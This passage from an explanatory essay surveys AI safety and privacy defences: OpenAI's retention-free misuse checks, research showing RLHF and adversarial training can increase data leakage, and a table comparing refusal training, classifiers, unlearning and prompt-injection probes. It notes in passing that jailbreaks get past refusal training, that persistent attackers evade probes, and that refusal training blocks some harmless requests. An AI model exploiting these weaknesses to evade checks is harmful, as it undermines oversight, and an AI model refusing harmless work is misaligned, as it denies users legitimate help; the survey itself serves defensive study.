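OpenAI's version handles this better. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) describes automated checks across related conversations that staff can't read. If the checks find something, OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity, which it can use to decide whether to act. The company's developer documentation now lists the scheme among its data options.

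However, a warning is hard to judge without seeing the conversation. A customer wrongly accused of planning a cyberattack might have to show OpenAI the records it wanted to keep private. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption and related tools can improve both safety and privacy, but lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. The benefit is also limited to organizations. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that it doesn't reach people on ordinary ChatGPT plans.

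### Defences that weaken one another

Training a model to behave better can make it more likely to reveal private information. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained several open models on human ratings of helpful and harmless answers. The models became better at recognizing unethical behaviour, but on average they also leaked more private details from their prompts. One plausible reason is that the ratings rewarded helpfulness, and repeating a detail when asked is helpful. The models were small by current standards, so a leading developer that trains its models specifically to protect privacy might well avoid this.

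*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) found that training an image classifier to resist manipulated pictures could make membership inference up to 4.5 times as effective. To resist manipulation, the classifier had to fit its training pictures more closely. Nobody seems to have shown the same effect for refusal training in language models, but a developer could check for it by running extraction tests before and after that training.

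Two privacy measures can also interfere with each other. If a developer removes near-duplicates before training with differential privacy, adding one record can cause several others to be removed, so the privacy guarantee no longer holds. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this.

The table compares the defences. Its column on leaks covers both memorized training text and files an agent can reach, because some defences protect only one.

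| Defence | Harmful outputs | Leaks of private data | Main cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stops most direct requests, but jailbreaks get past it | Hides memorized text without removing it | Refuses some harmless requests |
| Misuse classifiers | Strong in the subjects they cover | Little, apart from blocking help with data theft | Block harmless work inside the safety margin |
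| Verbatim filters | Stop only text copied from a known source | Stop long exact passages, but miss short details and altered wording | Can reveal what was in the training data |
| Removing duplicates | No real effect | Greatly reduces memorization of repeated text | Can undermine a differential privacy guarantee |
| Filtering training data | Strong if the subject is separable, as malware is not | Removes the details that the filter recognizes | Can expose other people's details |
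| Differentially private training | Almost no effect | Strong for memorized details that appear once | Large loss of quality |
| Unlearning | Often hides knowledge that fine-tuning brings back | Has the same weakness | Comparing versions may show what the developer deleted |
| Prompt-injection probes | Stop some harmful actions that an outsider triggers | Protect files an agent can reach, but not memorized text | Persistent attackers still get through |
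| Permissions on files and tools | Limit an agent's actions, but not its advice | Strong for files, with no effect on memorized text | Make agents less useful |
| Rate limits and monitoring | Make repeated attempts slower and easier to notice | Do the same for bulk extraction, but can miss a single lookup | Monitoring may require a store of private conversations |
| Identity checks | Keep risky help for vetted users | Essential for files and records, but little use for memorized text | Exclude some legitimate users and collect personal information |
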